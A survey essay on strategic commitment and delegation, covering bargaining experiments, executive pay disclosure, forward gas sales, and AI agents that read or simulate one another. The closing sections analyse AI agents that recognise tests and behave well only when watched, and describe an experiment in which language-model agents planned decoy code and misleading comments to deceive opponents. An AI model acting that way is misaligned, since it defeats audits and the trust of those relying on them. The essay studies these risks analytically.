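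Such learning may be slower in markets. Poulsen and Roos compare their result with a duopoly experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which each firm could choose its output early or wait. Choosing early was always better, yet a substantial share of players waited, and that share fell very slowly. One explanation they discuss is that players see the danger of moving second more easily when dividing a sum of money than when they must also work out how outputs determine profits.

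### Delegates at the bargaining table

In the experiments described so far, the leader acted for himself rather than through a delegate, so the follower needed only to know what he had done. If she sees a contract instead, she must also work out how it will make the delegate behave. Good evidence that people respond to a slightly unreliable report of an action is therefore weaker evidence that they would respond to a slightly unreliable report of a contract. The experiments with delegates compare contracts that the other side can see with contracts that it cannot, and none of them adds a small error to the report.

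Fershtman and Gneezy studied the use of delegates in the ultimatum game, both for the proposer, who makes the offer, and for the responder, who accepts or refuses it. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that a delegate helped whichever side sent him when the other side could see his incentives. The theory of delegation predicts this result for the responder.

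Sending a delegate reduced the responder's share when the proposer could not see what the delegate was paid for. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that the delegate seemed more willing than the responder to accept tough offers.

In Koçkesen and Ok's game, the proposer could take a hidden contract as either tough or weak. The proposers in this experiment tended to take it as weak. This is evidence against relying on forward induction to make secret contracts work, but it is not conclusive, because hiring a delegate can signal anything only if the responder could have chosen not to hire one, and Chlaß and Miettinen describe the delegates in the experiment as mandated.

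Real responders, unlike the one in Koçkesen and Ok's game, are tough even without a delegate. In that game, player 2 gets only $1 if she plays for herself, so a delegate can hardly make her position worse. In ultimatum experiments, according to Chlaß and Miettinen, proposers offer 40–50% of the money on average, and responders are very likely to refuse 20% or less. A responder who might refuse out of anger has a credible threat without any contract, and she may lose it if she sends a delegate who earns money by agreeing.

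Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was optional or required. Commitment cannot explain this, because in theory the proposer can already claim nearly everything without a delegate. A responder may be less willing to refuse a low offer if refusing also hurts the delegate, or may blame the delegate for the offer instead of the proposer.

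A proposer who benefits in this way has reason to claim that he has a delegate even when he does not. *Lying about Delegation* describes an ultimatum experiment in which the proposer could make the decision himself or hand it to a third party, and the responder could not check which he had done. The proposer could also send her a message about his choice, and some proposers who had made the decision themselves claimed to have delegated it. A rival has the same problem as these responders when it cannot verify what an owner announces about a manager's bonus.

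### Commitments that people do not fully use

Even when a commitment is public and binding, people may demand less than they could get. In an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, a proposer divided 12 euros after the responder had announced the smallest offer she would accept. She could not accept less later, and the proposer knew this. If they failed to agree, he got 2 euros and she got nothing. She could therefore have insisted on 10 euros, since he would still have received 2. Responders asked for about half the money or slightly more.

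Responders who committed first had the same incentives as proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game but were less aggressive. With commitment, almost every pair agreed in the late rounds, while refusals remained common in the ordinary game. Chlaß and Miettinen think that a wish to return fair treatment and a concern that both sides should have equal opportunities best explain the pattern.

In another version, both sides could commit at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, because they could wait and claim whatever the responder's commitment left over. Many proposers committed to an equal split anyway. Responders stayed even closer to an equal split than they did when only they could commit.

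Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to the problem of renegotiable contracts. Responders chose a minimum offer and the cost they would pay for accepting less. Suppose a responder demands at least 6 but would pay only 2 for backing down. If the proposer offers 3, the responder does better to accept and keep 1 than to refuse and get nothing, so her demand for 6 is not credible. It would be credible if backing down cost her 6 or more.

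Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, but responders often chose a cost too low to make their demand credible. People seem better at recognising a credible commitment in an opponent than at making one. The experiment tests renegotiation only partly, because responders could back down without persuading a delegate to change a contract.

### Managers with a sales bonus

*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) is the most direct test of Fershtman and Judd's model. Owners in a duopoly chose between paying their managers based on profit alone and adding a bonus for sales. The model predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did.

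The paper argues that the owners were right, because the managers did not behave as the theory predicts when only one of them had a bonus. In the market example, a bonus of 3 is profitable only if it leads the rival to cut its output from 4 units to about 3. If the rival cuts to 3.5 and firm 1's manager responds optimally, firm 1 earns 15.81, slightly less than the 16 it would earn without a bonus. The mild overreaction that Müller and colleagues found among followers would therefore make such a bonus unprofitable.

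A smaller bonus might still have been profitable. If the rival always made only half the predicted cut, firm 1's best bonus in the market example would be about 1.4, and its profit would be 16.46. The owners in the experiment could choose between only two contracts, so they could not try a smaller bonus. By mostly leaving out the bonus, they also avoided the prisoner's dilemma that delegation creates.

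## Evidence from firms

Owners in the laboratory experiments mostly left out the sales bonus, but real companies often pay for sales. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, found explicit rewards for market share in executive contracts at car makers and investment banks. A board can have many reasons for such a reward, so its existence doesn't show that the board wanted to influence competitors. A change in contracts once rivals can read them would be stronger evidence. In Katz's benchmark, a secret bonus has no value as a commitment, so a board that wants one only for that purpose should add it when the terms become public.

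### A rule that made pay terms public

US companies had long published how much they paid their top executives. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring them to explain how they set that pay, including which performance measures they used and what an executive earned for reaching each target. In his doctoral thesis, *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (2018), Bloomfield examined whether boards responded by basing more of their chief executives' pay on revenue. He published a later version as *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (2021), but the detailed figures below come from the thesis.

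Pay based on revenue commits a manager to higher output because he then ignores part of the production cost. Suppose each unit in the market example costs 6 to make. A manager paid half on profit and half on revenue acts as if each unit cost 3, so he produces as much as he would with a bonus of 3 per unit.

The owner gains only if rivals respond by producing less. Bloomfield therefore expected the change in industries he calls Cournot, where firms produce less when a rival expands, and not in those he calls Bertrand, where they respond by cutting prices. Within the Cournot industries, he expected it mainly from firms with large market shares, since a small firm has little effect on its rivals' output however it pays its manager.

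The rule took effect in two steps, so he could compare two groups of companies. Those whose financial year ended after 15 December had to comply for 2006, and the rest a year later. If disclosure caused the change, revenue-based pay should have spread among the first group in 2006 and the second in 2007.

The larger firms in Cournot industries followed this pattern. In 2006 the share that paid on revenue rose by about 10 percentage points in the first group and stayed flat in the second. A year later it rose by about 12 points in the second group. After allowing for permanent differences between firms and changes common to all of them, Bloomfield estimates the first-year effect at 10 to 13 points. That is a large change, because only about 15% of firms in these industries had paid on revenue before.

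Companies whose fiscal years end in December differ from other companies, and some outside event could have affected them first. But that explanation would also have to account for why the other companies followed exactly when the rule began to apply to them. Bloomfield found no similar change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in the share of pay that depended on performance.

### Which industries count

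The division of industries is the weaker part of the study. Bloomfield used three methods. The first uses quarterly results to estimate whether a firm gains less from extra sales when its rivals sell more. The second treats industries with a lot of plant and equipment as Cournot, because their firms cannot change output quickly. The third takes low spending on research or advertising as a sign that an industry's products are much alike.

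The three methods agree on only 21 of the 48 industries, so nobody can say with much confidence which firms should have responded to the rule. Steel, for example, is a Bertrand industry by the first method and a Cournot industry by the other two. Bloomfield reasonably finds it reassuring that methods with such different flaws give similar results.

In Bertrand industries, the estimated first-year effect is between zero and 4 points. The standard errors are large enough that the gap between Cournot and Bertrand industries could be due to chance. A comparison that uses firms of every size gives better evidence. After the rule, revenue-based pay spread towards firms with large market shares, significantly more so in Cournot industries than in other industries.

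When Bloomfield compared firms only with others in the same industry and year, larger firms in Bertrand industries became less likely, relative to smaller ones, to base managers' pay on revenue. This fits Fershtman and Judd's result that owners who compete on price want managers who are less keen on sales.

Even so, commitment can explain only a small part of revenue-based pay. The correlations in the thesis imply that, over the whole period, about 24% of firms in Cournot industries used such pay, compared with about 40% in Bertrand industries, where a visible sales bonus should hurt the owner.

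### Whether rivals backed off

A change in contracts shows that boards behaved as if rivals were reading them, but it doesn't show that rivals read them or cut their output. Bloomfield looked for evidence of this in production costs and describes his findings as only suggestive.

Firms that adopted revenue-based pay had production costs about 5% higher relative to their assets, whether or not they had to disclose the pay arrangement. The theory predicts this, because a manager responds to his own pay even if nobody else knows about it. Managers were also about ten times as likely to just reach a revenue target as to just miss it. They evidently cared about the targets, though some may have reached them by bringing sales forward from the next year instead of producing more.

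The evidence about rivals is much thinner. Bloomfield reports that in Cournot industries a typical increase in rivals' disclosed revenue-based pay went with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs. But the coefficient behind that figure measures the difference between Cournot and Bertrand industries. Adding his coefficients together gives a fall of only 0.9% to 1.5% within Cournot industries. The same calculation for all rivals' revenue-based pay, disclosed or not, gives a fall of about 1.5%, although the coefficients are not statistically significant. These estimates give little support to the claim that firms respond only to contracts they can see.

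In the published article, Bloomfield finds that the change in pay coincided with higher spending on production and lower margins. The market example predicts both when each owner pays a visible bonus. Neither firm in that example produces less than before, so a study of a whole industry may find no rival that cut its output even if the theory is right.

Output would also rise and margins would also fall if managers ignored each other's pay. Suppose both managers had a bonus of 2.4 but each expected the other firm to keep making 4 units. Each would make 5.2, and the margin would fall to 1.6. This pattern therefore shows that managers responded to their own pay, but not that they responded to their rivals' pay.

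### Investors read the same documents

The regulator wrote the rule for investors, and boards may have had investors in mind when they changed managers' contracts. Zheng and Zou found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings reports after the 2006 disclosures, apparently because investors knew more about what managers were trying to achieve. Nobody has comparably direct evidence that competitors used the disclosures.

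Companies may also copy each other's pay plans once they can read them. Virginia Tech's *Executive pay is starting to look the same everywhere* (2025) describes research suggesting that transparency rules push firms towards similar plans. Copying could help spread revenue-based pay, but it doesn't easily explain why the spread depended on both market share and the type of competition.

Another explanation is that boards want to protect managers from costs outside the managers' control. According to Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues (2020), nearly every bonus plan uses a measure from the income statement, but most of these measures exclude some expenses, and revenue excludes all of them. If costs had become harder to predict around 2006, boards would have had a reason to switch measures. They would probably also have changed how much of managers' pay was at risk, but Bloomfield's thesis did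 not find such a change.

Choi, Gipper and Shi (2025), in *Executive pay transparency and relative performance evaluation*, study another possible effect of the same rule. They propose that closer monitoring leads boards to judge executives by how their firm performs relative to other firms. If so, the rule could have changed competition in a second way, because a manager who is paid more for outperforming rivals gains when they do badly.

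A later US rule shows how researchers might test competitors' responses more directly. It made companies report a new measure of what they had actually paid their executives, including for some earlier years. *Pay versus performance and investor voting decisions*, a 2026 study of that rule, found that shareholders voted less favourably when this figure was high relative to traditionally reported pay and share returns were weak. Figures that investors had not yet seen had no comparable relation to their votes. The study doesn't cover rivals, but researchers could make the same comparison for them. If rivals respond to disclosed incentives, their output should follow the terms they have read, not terms published later.

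### Terms that boards can still adjust

Before 2006, companies could publish their pay terms, but few did. Bloomfield cites research finding that, from 1993 to 2003, firms routinely departed from plans they had voluntarily disclosed. A rival therefore had little reason to believe such a plan. Under the 2006 rule, a board that ignores its own targets has to explain why. Gipper found that executive pay rose after the rule and suggests that disclosure can bind a board to its plan.

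However, published pay terms bind firms only loosely. Kim and Shin, in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance*, found that firms often adjust earnings per share after the fact when they set bonuses, and that the practice has become more common since 2006. Their finding concerns earnings rather than revenue, but a board that can decide afterwards which results count can also tell a manager privately that it won't punish him for missing a revenue target when expansion would have been unprofitable. Such an understanding is a secret renegotiation, and rivals who suspected one would ignore the published target. Bloomfield's data contain only published terms, so they can't rule it out.

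### Gas sold in advance

A firm can also commit itself without a delegate by selling part of its output before the market opens. In *Do Firms Sell Forward for Strategic Reasons?*, Van Eijkel and Moraga-González (2010) examined whether firms in the Dutch wholesale gas market sell forward for this purpose.

In a forward sale, the seller agrees today on a price for gas it will deliver later. It sells the rest of its gas on the spot market, close to the day of delivery. A low spot price doesn't reduce what the seller earns on gas it has already sold, so the seller has less reason to hold back output. In the market example, a firm that sells 3 units forward has the same best reply as one whose manager gets a bonus of 3 per unit. So if rivals know about forward sales, the outcomes are the same as with visible bonuses, whether one firm sells forward or both do.

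Sellers may also sell forward to protect themselves against a fall in price. Van Eijkel and Moraga-González separate this motive from the motive to commit by examining how each changes as more sellers enter. When demand is weak, all sellers cut their spot sales, so with more sellers, each bears less of the shock and needs less protection. The motive to commit becomes stronger, because a forward sale can reduce the output of more rivals.

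The table gives the shares that the study's model predicts. The middle column assumes that rivals see nothing and uses the study's rough estimate of how much risk matters to sellers. The last column assumes that rivals see everything and that sellers don't mind risk.

| Number of sellers | Share sold forward to reduce risk | Share sold forward to commit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 67% |
| 5 | 44% | 80% |
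| 10 | 25% | 90% |

Dutch sellers may not have been able to see each other's forward sales. Most trades were private deals between two parties, and the organised exchange was anonymous. Sellers could read price indices that specialist firms compiled from a limited number of recent trades, and perhaps infer from them how much their rivals had sold in total.

The data cover the 63 months from April 2003 to June 2008, when the number of firms that supplied 80% of the gas rose from about five to twelve. The study estimates an 83% chance that sellers observe or correctly infer each other's forward sales. In the market example with a contract that may leak, a chance that high would preserve about 94% of the gain from a public contract. The estimate for risk reduction was too imprecise to show that it mattered. The published version, *Do firms sell forward for strategic reasons?* (2016), also concludes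 that strategic motives were important.

The 83% is less reliable than it looks. In this model, sellers who want only to reduce risk never sell more than two thirds of their gas forward, however cautious they are. The Dutch sellers sold between 71% and 84% forward in an average month of each year, so under the model some of those sales must be due to commitment, whatever the number of sellers. These shares depend on how the study classifies trades. It counts everything agreed more than a day ahead as a forward sale and uses an average rate to remove resales by speculators.

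The direct relation between forward sales and the number of sellers is weak. The ratio of total to forward sales fell by 0.01 for each additional seller, a change that is not statistically significant at the usual level. The market was also new in 2003 and grew rapidly. Van Eijkel and Moraga-González find signs that sellers were learning to use it, which could have raised forward sales while new firms happened to be arriving.

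No rule changed what Dutch sellers could see, so the study cannot show that greater visibility led them to sell more forward. Instead, it infers from their forward sales that they expected rivals to notice. The sellers might have been wrong, and the study has no data on how individual firms responded because it could not identify the parties to each trade.

The model also assumes that a seller either learns its rivals' true positions or knows that it has learned nothing. Van Eijkel and Moraga-González acknowledge that Bagwell's result would apply if sellers could see a wrong price, at least if they do not randomise. A price index built from a few private trades seems closer to Bagwell's unreliable signal than to a report that sometimes fails to arrive. A seller that has sold gas forward can also buy it back in the same anonymous market, so a rival who once knew its position could not be sure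 it was unchanged.

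## How transparent AI agents would have to be

An AI agent is a program, today usually based on a large language model, that bargains, buys or sells for its owner, a person or firm. The owner is the principal and the agent is the delegate. The delegation contract consists of the agent's code, the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to a text) and the owner's instructions (the prompt). These are all computer files, which the owner could in principle give to the other side, whereas a seller in the Dutch gas market could only estimate what its rivals had sold in advance.

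A counterparty that has these files still has to work out what the agent will do and be sure that the agent it meets runs on them. The first models assumed that the counterparty could do both.

### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so both defect.

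Now suppose each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*.

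In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study a broader class of games in which players submit devices that respond to one another. Assuming each device recognises the others exactly, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could get while the others were punishing it. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an upper limit on how well advanced agents could cooperate, and say current systems lack such abilities.

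They also show why an owner may not want to reveal everything. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. But it keeps the inspectors out because they would also find its weak point, which the other country could then attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices avoid this problem by disclosing private information only to devices that are committed to the agreed outcome. A buyer has a similar problem if its agent's prompt contains the highest price it will pay. Publishing the prompt might show that the agent keeps its promises, but the seller would also learn how much to ask.

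*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) proves that complete transparency is impossible. Suppose there were a complete list of rules for responding to an opponent's rule. Somebody could then write a rule that responds to each rule on the list differently from the way that rule responds to itself. The new rule would differ from every rule on the list, so the list could not have been complete. Limiting players to computer programs avoids this contradiction, but Wärneryd avoids it by letting players see less of each other's rules.

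In one of his examples, a player learns only which of two groups the other's rule belongs to. Rules in the first group cooperate with members of that group, and rules in the second defect against them. If both players choose a rule that cooperates with the first group and defects against the second, both cooperate. Neither gains by planning to defect, because that would put its rule in the second group and the other player would defect too. Players therefore need to know what the other side plans to do to a cooperator, but they don't need to recognise exact copies of themselves.

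This is encouraging for AI agents, because a counterparty that could establish that one fact would not need to understand the agent's weights. But in Wärneryd's model the group labels are always accurate.

### When the reading is sometimes wrong

Programs can cooperate despite quite large errors in reading each other's code, even though Bagwell's theorem seems to imply that commitments based on reading code are unlikely to work, since nobody reads it perfectly.

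Suppose that an agent cooperates only if it reads the other as a conditional cooperator like itself, and that each reading is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other. The figures that follow are a calculation from the payoffs above, not a published result. When two such agents meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so each expects to earn

3(1 − ε)² + 5ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 3 − ε − ε².

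An agent that always defects earns 5 if the conditional cooperator misreads it and 1 if not, an average of 1 + 4ε, where ε is the error rate. Conditional cooperation earns more as long as ε is below about 0.37.

| Error rate | Conditional cooperator meeting its own type | Defector meeting a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2.99 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 2.89 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 2.61 | 2.20 |
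| 37% | 2.49 | 2.48 |
| 40% | 2.44 | 2.60 |

The damage is gradual here because the programs, unlike Bagwell's follower, cannot dismiss a signal after receiving it. A program that classifies the other agent as a defector will defect, even if its owner would have thought the signal was very probably a false alarm.

The response has to be visible to the other side as well as fixed in advance. Suppose the follower in the two-quantity game had to write a program before the leader moved, and nobody could read it. She would still write "always play S" if she expected S, to avoid the small loss from acting on false signals, and the leader would still be tempted to play C. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an owner whose program ignored its readings would be worse off, because the other agent reads that program too and would probably classify it as a different type.

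If the response of the agent that reads the leader's program is also visible, that agent can commit too, and might use its commitment against the leader. In the two-quantity game, if the leader could read the follower's program, the follower would do best to write "always play C", just as she would hire a delegate who is paid only for playing C.

Even if agents can read each other perfectly, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. An agent that cooperates conditionally gains nothing among defectors when it reads them correctly, and loses when it misreads them. Transparency makes cooperation possible, but owners still have to expect each other's agents to cooperate.

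Disguise is a greater danger than random error. Suppose conditional cooperators always recognise each other, but a defector can pass as one of them with probability m. The defector then earns 1 + 4m on average, which exceeds the 3 that cooperators earn with each other once m is above one half. A low error rate on ordinary programs therefore gives little protection if somebody can write a defector that nearly always passes.

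Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, treat the two kinds of error separately. Their players choose *codes of conduct*, which specify how everyone should play and how to respond to signals about the other side's code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 5, defecting alone pays 6, and the lower payoffs are still 1 and 0. Let p be the chance of a false alarm and q the chance of detecting a different code. Following the code earns 5 − 4p and defecting earns 6 − 5q, so cooperation holds if q is above 0.2 + 0.8p. Without false alarms, a 20% chance of detection is enough, compared with 50% in the game above, because a player here gains less by defecting against a cooperator and loses more if caught.

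Repetition further reduces the chance of detection needed to sustain cooperation. Block and Levine find that 10% is enough in a two-round game with no false alarms. By the same reasoning, ten rounds require only about 2.4%. The most tempting plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains a little in one round but, if the other side detects the plan at the start, loses the benefit of cooperation in every round. However, the assumption of no false alarms matters more in a long game, because a single false alarm at the start could prevent cooperation in every round.

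Block and Levine suggest that a program without time to read all of the other's code could compare a random sample of lines with its own. Suppose two 1,000-line programs differ in one line, which makes one of them defect in the last round. A program that checks 50 lines has a 5% chance of finding the difference. With Block and Levine's payoffs, that chance is too small to support cooperation in a one-round game but large enough in a five-round game. The peer-reviewed version, *Codes of conduct, private information and repeated games*, also finds that weak information about intentions can support a wide range of outcomes in repeated play.

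Not every player has to inspect an agent directly. In Block and Levine's *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (2012), only some players receive informative signals, and they share them truthfully in equilibrium. These players resemble an auditor who inspects an agent for everybody else. An auditor often has nothing to gain from either honesty or lying. In the paper, informed players in that position tell the truth because others might detect a code of conduct that allows lying.

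Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, do not use programs. A *translucent* player believes that if she changed her strategy, the other player might change his too. *Translucent Players* (2016) considers a player who thinks the other would detect a switch with probability α and respond to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she would expect 5 − 4α from defecting against a cooperator, so she cooperates if α is at least one half. This is the same threshold as for a disguised defector, but here α is the probability she believes in. If she is wrong and the other player cannot detect a switch, she would have earned more by defecting.

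### Running the agent to see what it does

A counterparty may be able to run a copy of an agent and watch what it does instead of reading its code. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) ask what happens if this costs money. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. She therefore keeps her money in the bank.

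The company then shares part of the source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in an isolated test environment and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, this option changes nothing, because the company usually plans to steal and Alice walks away without checking. In the other, the company plans to steal 7% of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average, she then gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

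Like the followers who had to pay to look, Alice checks only because the company sometimes cheats. If the check cost $1,000, she would use it just as often, but the company would steal only 1% of the time. She would stop paying for it at a price above $20,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that simulation can help both sides when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can harm both, for instance when they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps something private.

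All this assumes that the AI cannot tell when it is in a test, or cannot act on the knowledge. A simple extension of the paper's example, not found in the paper itself, shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the company's AI recognises a test with probability a, behaves honestly when it does, and steals otherwise. Even if Alice checks every time, the AI passes with probability a, so stealing earns the company $150,000 × a on average, compared with $25,000 for honesty. If the AI recognises more than one test in six, stealing earns more however often Alice checks, and she should keep her money in the bank.

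Developers reported in 2025 and 2026 that their models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that a model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its answer. Test results and written reasoning are therefore both imperfect evidence.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may act differently after a test than during it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) extends the analysis to such agents. In the first model, a test reveals the action the AI will take later. If the AI instead makes a fresh random choice each time and steals 7% of the time, it has a 93% chance of passing a single test. If it passes, Alice still faces a 7% chance of theft, the same as without the test.

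### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models understand strategic programs. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and disguised class names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string.

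The weaker models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% accuracy on the original programs. The models were less accurate on the 85 programs that randomise.

The 12% error rate is well below the 37% limit calculated above, but the comparison is too favorable because the programs came from a public research library and nobody had written them to fool the models reading them. The errors may not be independent either, since a program that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead another. Later models probably read code better than those of 2025, but they may also be better at writing code that hides what it does.

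In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play two games against each other. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour. Each pair of agents met ten times. Between meetings, the agents could study each other's last program and rewrite their own, and during play the programs could read each other's current code. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group could mislead the opponent where this helped.

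Only the agents allowed to deceive made much use of feints, according to another language model that classified the programs. These agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. One planned to predict its opponent's next move while presenting its program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The plan included a decoy function and a misleading comment, but the finished program contained neither, and a reader could follow the prediction step by step. The attempt was clumsy, but the plan clearly accounted for an opponent that would judge the agent by its code.

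The programs examined each other's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. The agents that wrote the programs kept responding to their opponents, and from the second meeting on, only 9.9% of the programs showed no clear reaction to the opponent's previous program. Much of the code reading therefore shifted from the programs to the agents. Because the agents can reconsider between meetings, the calculation with fixed responses does not cover them.

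Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Readable code therefore did not reliably favour cooperation. They cite an earlier study in which transparent agents, trained by trial and error, failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

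Their closest test of conditional cooperation used ten pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent independently wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate if the other's code looked similar. Over 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

Reading code may have contributed little to that result. The instructions also suggested that programs start by cooperating and, if in doubt, fall back on *tit-for-tat*, which copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat programs that start by cooperating will cooperate for ever, even if neither reads the other's code. A comparison with programs that could not see the other's code would show how much the reading contributed.

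In all these experiments, the agents exchanged short Python programs, but opponents could not see the plans behind the programs or the weights of the language models that wrote them. An agent that uses a language model to make each decision has no short program to show. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of another agent's code, which makes program equilibrium more practical but some misreading unavoidable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their assumption of perfect transparency may overstate what agents could learn about each other in other settings.

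### Hidden prompts, updates, audits and tests

Many firms may use the same well-known model, each with a private prompt. A rival then knows which model a firm has delegated to but not what the firm told it to do, so the prompt is a secret contract. An instruction to expand output would not make the rival cut back, because the rival cannot see it. Showing the rival the prompt would help only if the firm could also prove that it had given the agent no other instructions.

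Dispositions that come from training may be more credible. A developer trains a model for many users, and a single owner usually can't retrain it for one negotiation. If a model is known to refuse to lie whatever its prompt says, a counterparty can rely on this without seeing the prompt, much as firm 2 could infer the commission that firm 1 paid for customer visits. As in Katz's exception, the owner doesn't choose the commitment and may not like it. The owner can also switch to another model, so the counterparty has to know which model it is dealing with.

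A secret prompt could still support a threat that the owner never expects to carry out, such as refusing low offers. But an opponent can infer little about the prompt's terms just from the use of an AI agent, since the owner may only want to save time.

An owner who updates an AI agent's prompt or weights is renegotiating its contract. This is unusually easy if the agent always follows its owner's latest instruction, because it will never refuse new terms. A human delegate may refuse them, as did the workers who could not check their firm's costs. If the agent has orders to reject low offers and a low offer arrives, the owner can change the orders before the agent replies.

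The time needed to change the terms does not protect them either, because an update may take only a few seconds. To make the terms binding, the owner would have to temporarily give up the power to change them, perhaps by letting a third party control updates. The owner would gain credibility but lose the ability to correct the agent's mistakes, which is a serious drawback while agents are still unreliable.

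An update does no harm if the counterparty sees it before moving. The counterparty therefore needs to know which version of the agent will act. An inspection report on last month's version is of little use if the owner may have replaced that version since.

A counterparty who is sure of an audit's result won't pay for it, but the agent's owner can. The 2024 paper on randomising agents mentions that an owner who wants trust might subsidise simulation or make its agent easier to understand. Suppose the company in Alice's example paid the $7,000 for every check and gave her a token reward for running it. She would always check, and the company would always be honest. It would earn about $18,000, which is far more than it gets if she walks away but less than the $25,000 it earns when she pays for the checks and sometimes trusts it without one. A company that already has some customers' trust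 may therefore see little reason to pay for audits.

An audit can also be wrong, which does more harm than having no audit. By Bagwell's argument, a counterparty that was certain what kind of agent it faced would ignore a bad report. But few counterparties should be that certain, because owners, like the leaders in Maggi's model, have private reasons for giving their agents different instructions.

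Tests sample an AI's behaviour, and the number a counterparty needs depends on the stakes. Alice gains $25,000 from an honest AI and loses $100,000 to a dishonest one, so she should trust it if the chance of theft is below 20%. If each test is an independent draw, 14 clean tests are fairly good evidence of this, because an AI that steals 20% of the time would pass them all only about 4% of the time. If she stood to lose $2.5 million for the same gain, the chance of theft would have to be below 1%, and she would need about 300 clean tests for similar evidence.

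Like the leaders in Muthukumar and Sahai's model, an owner who wants others to trust its agent should make it more reliable than they require, so that an unlucky run of tests doesn't put them off. More tests help only if the agent behaves in them as it would in real use. If it recognises the tests, 300 clean results may show only that it behaves well when it thinks somebody is watching.
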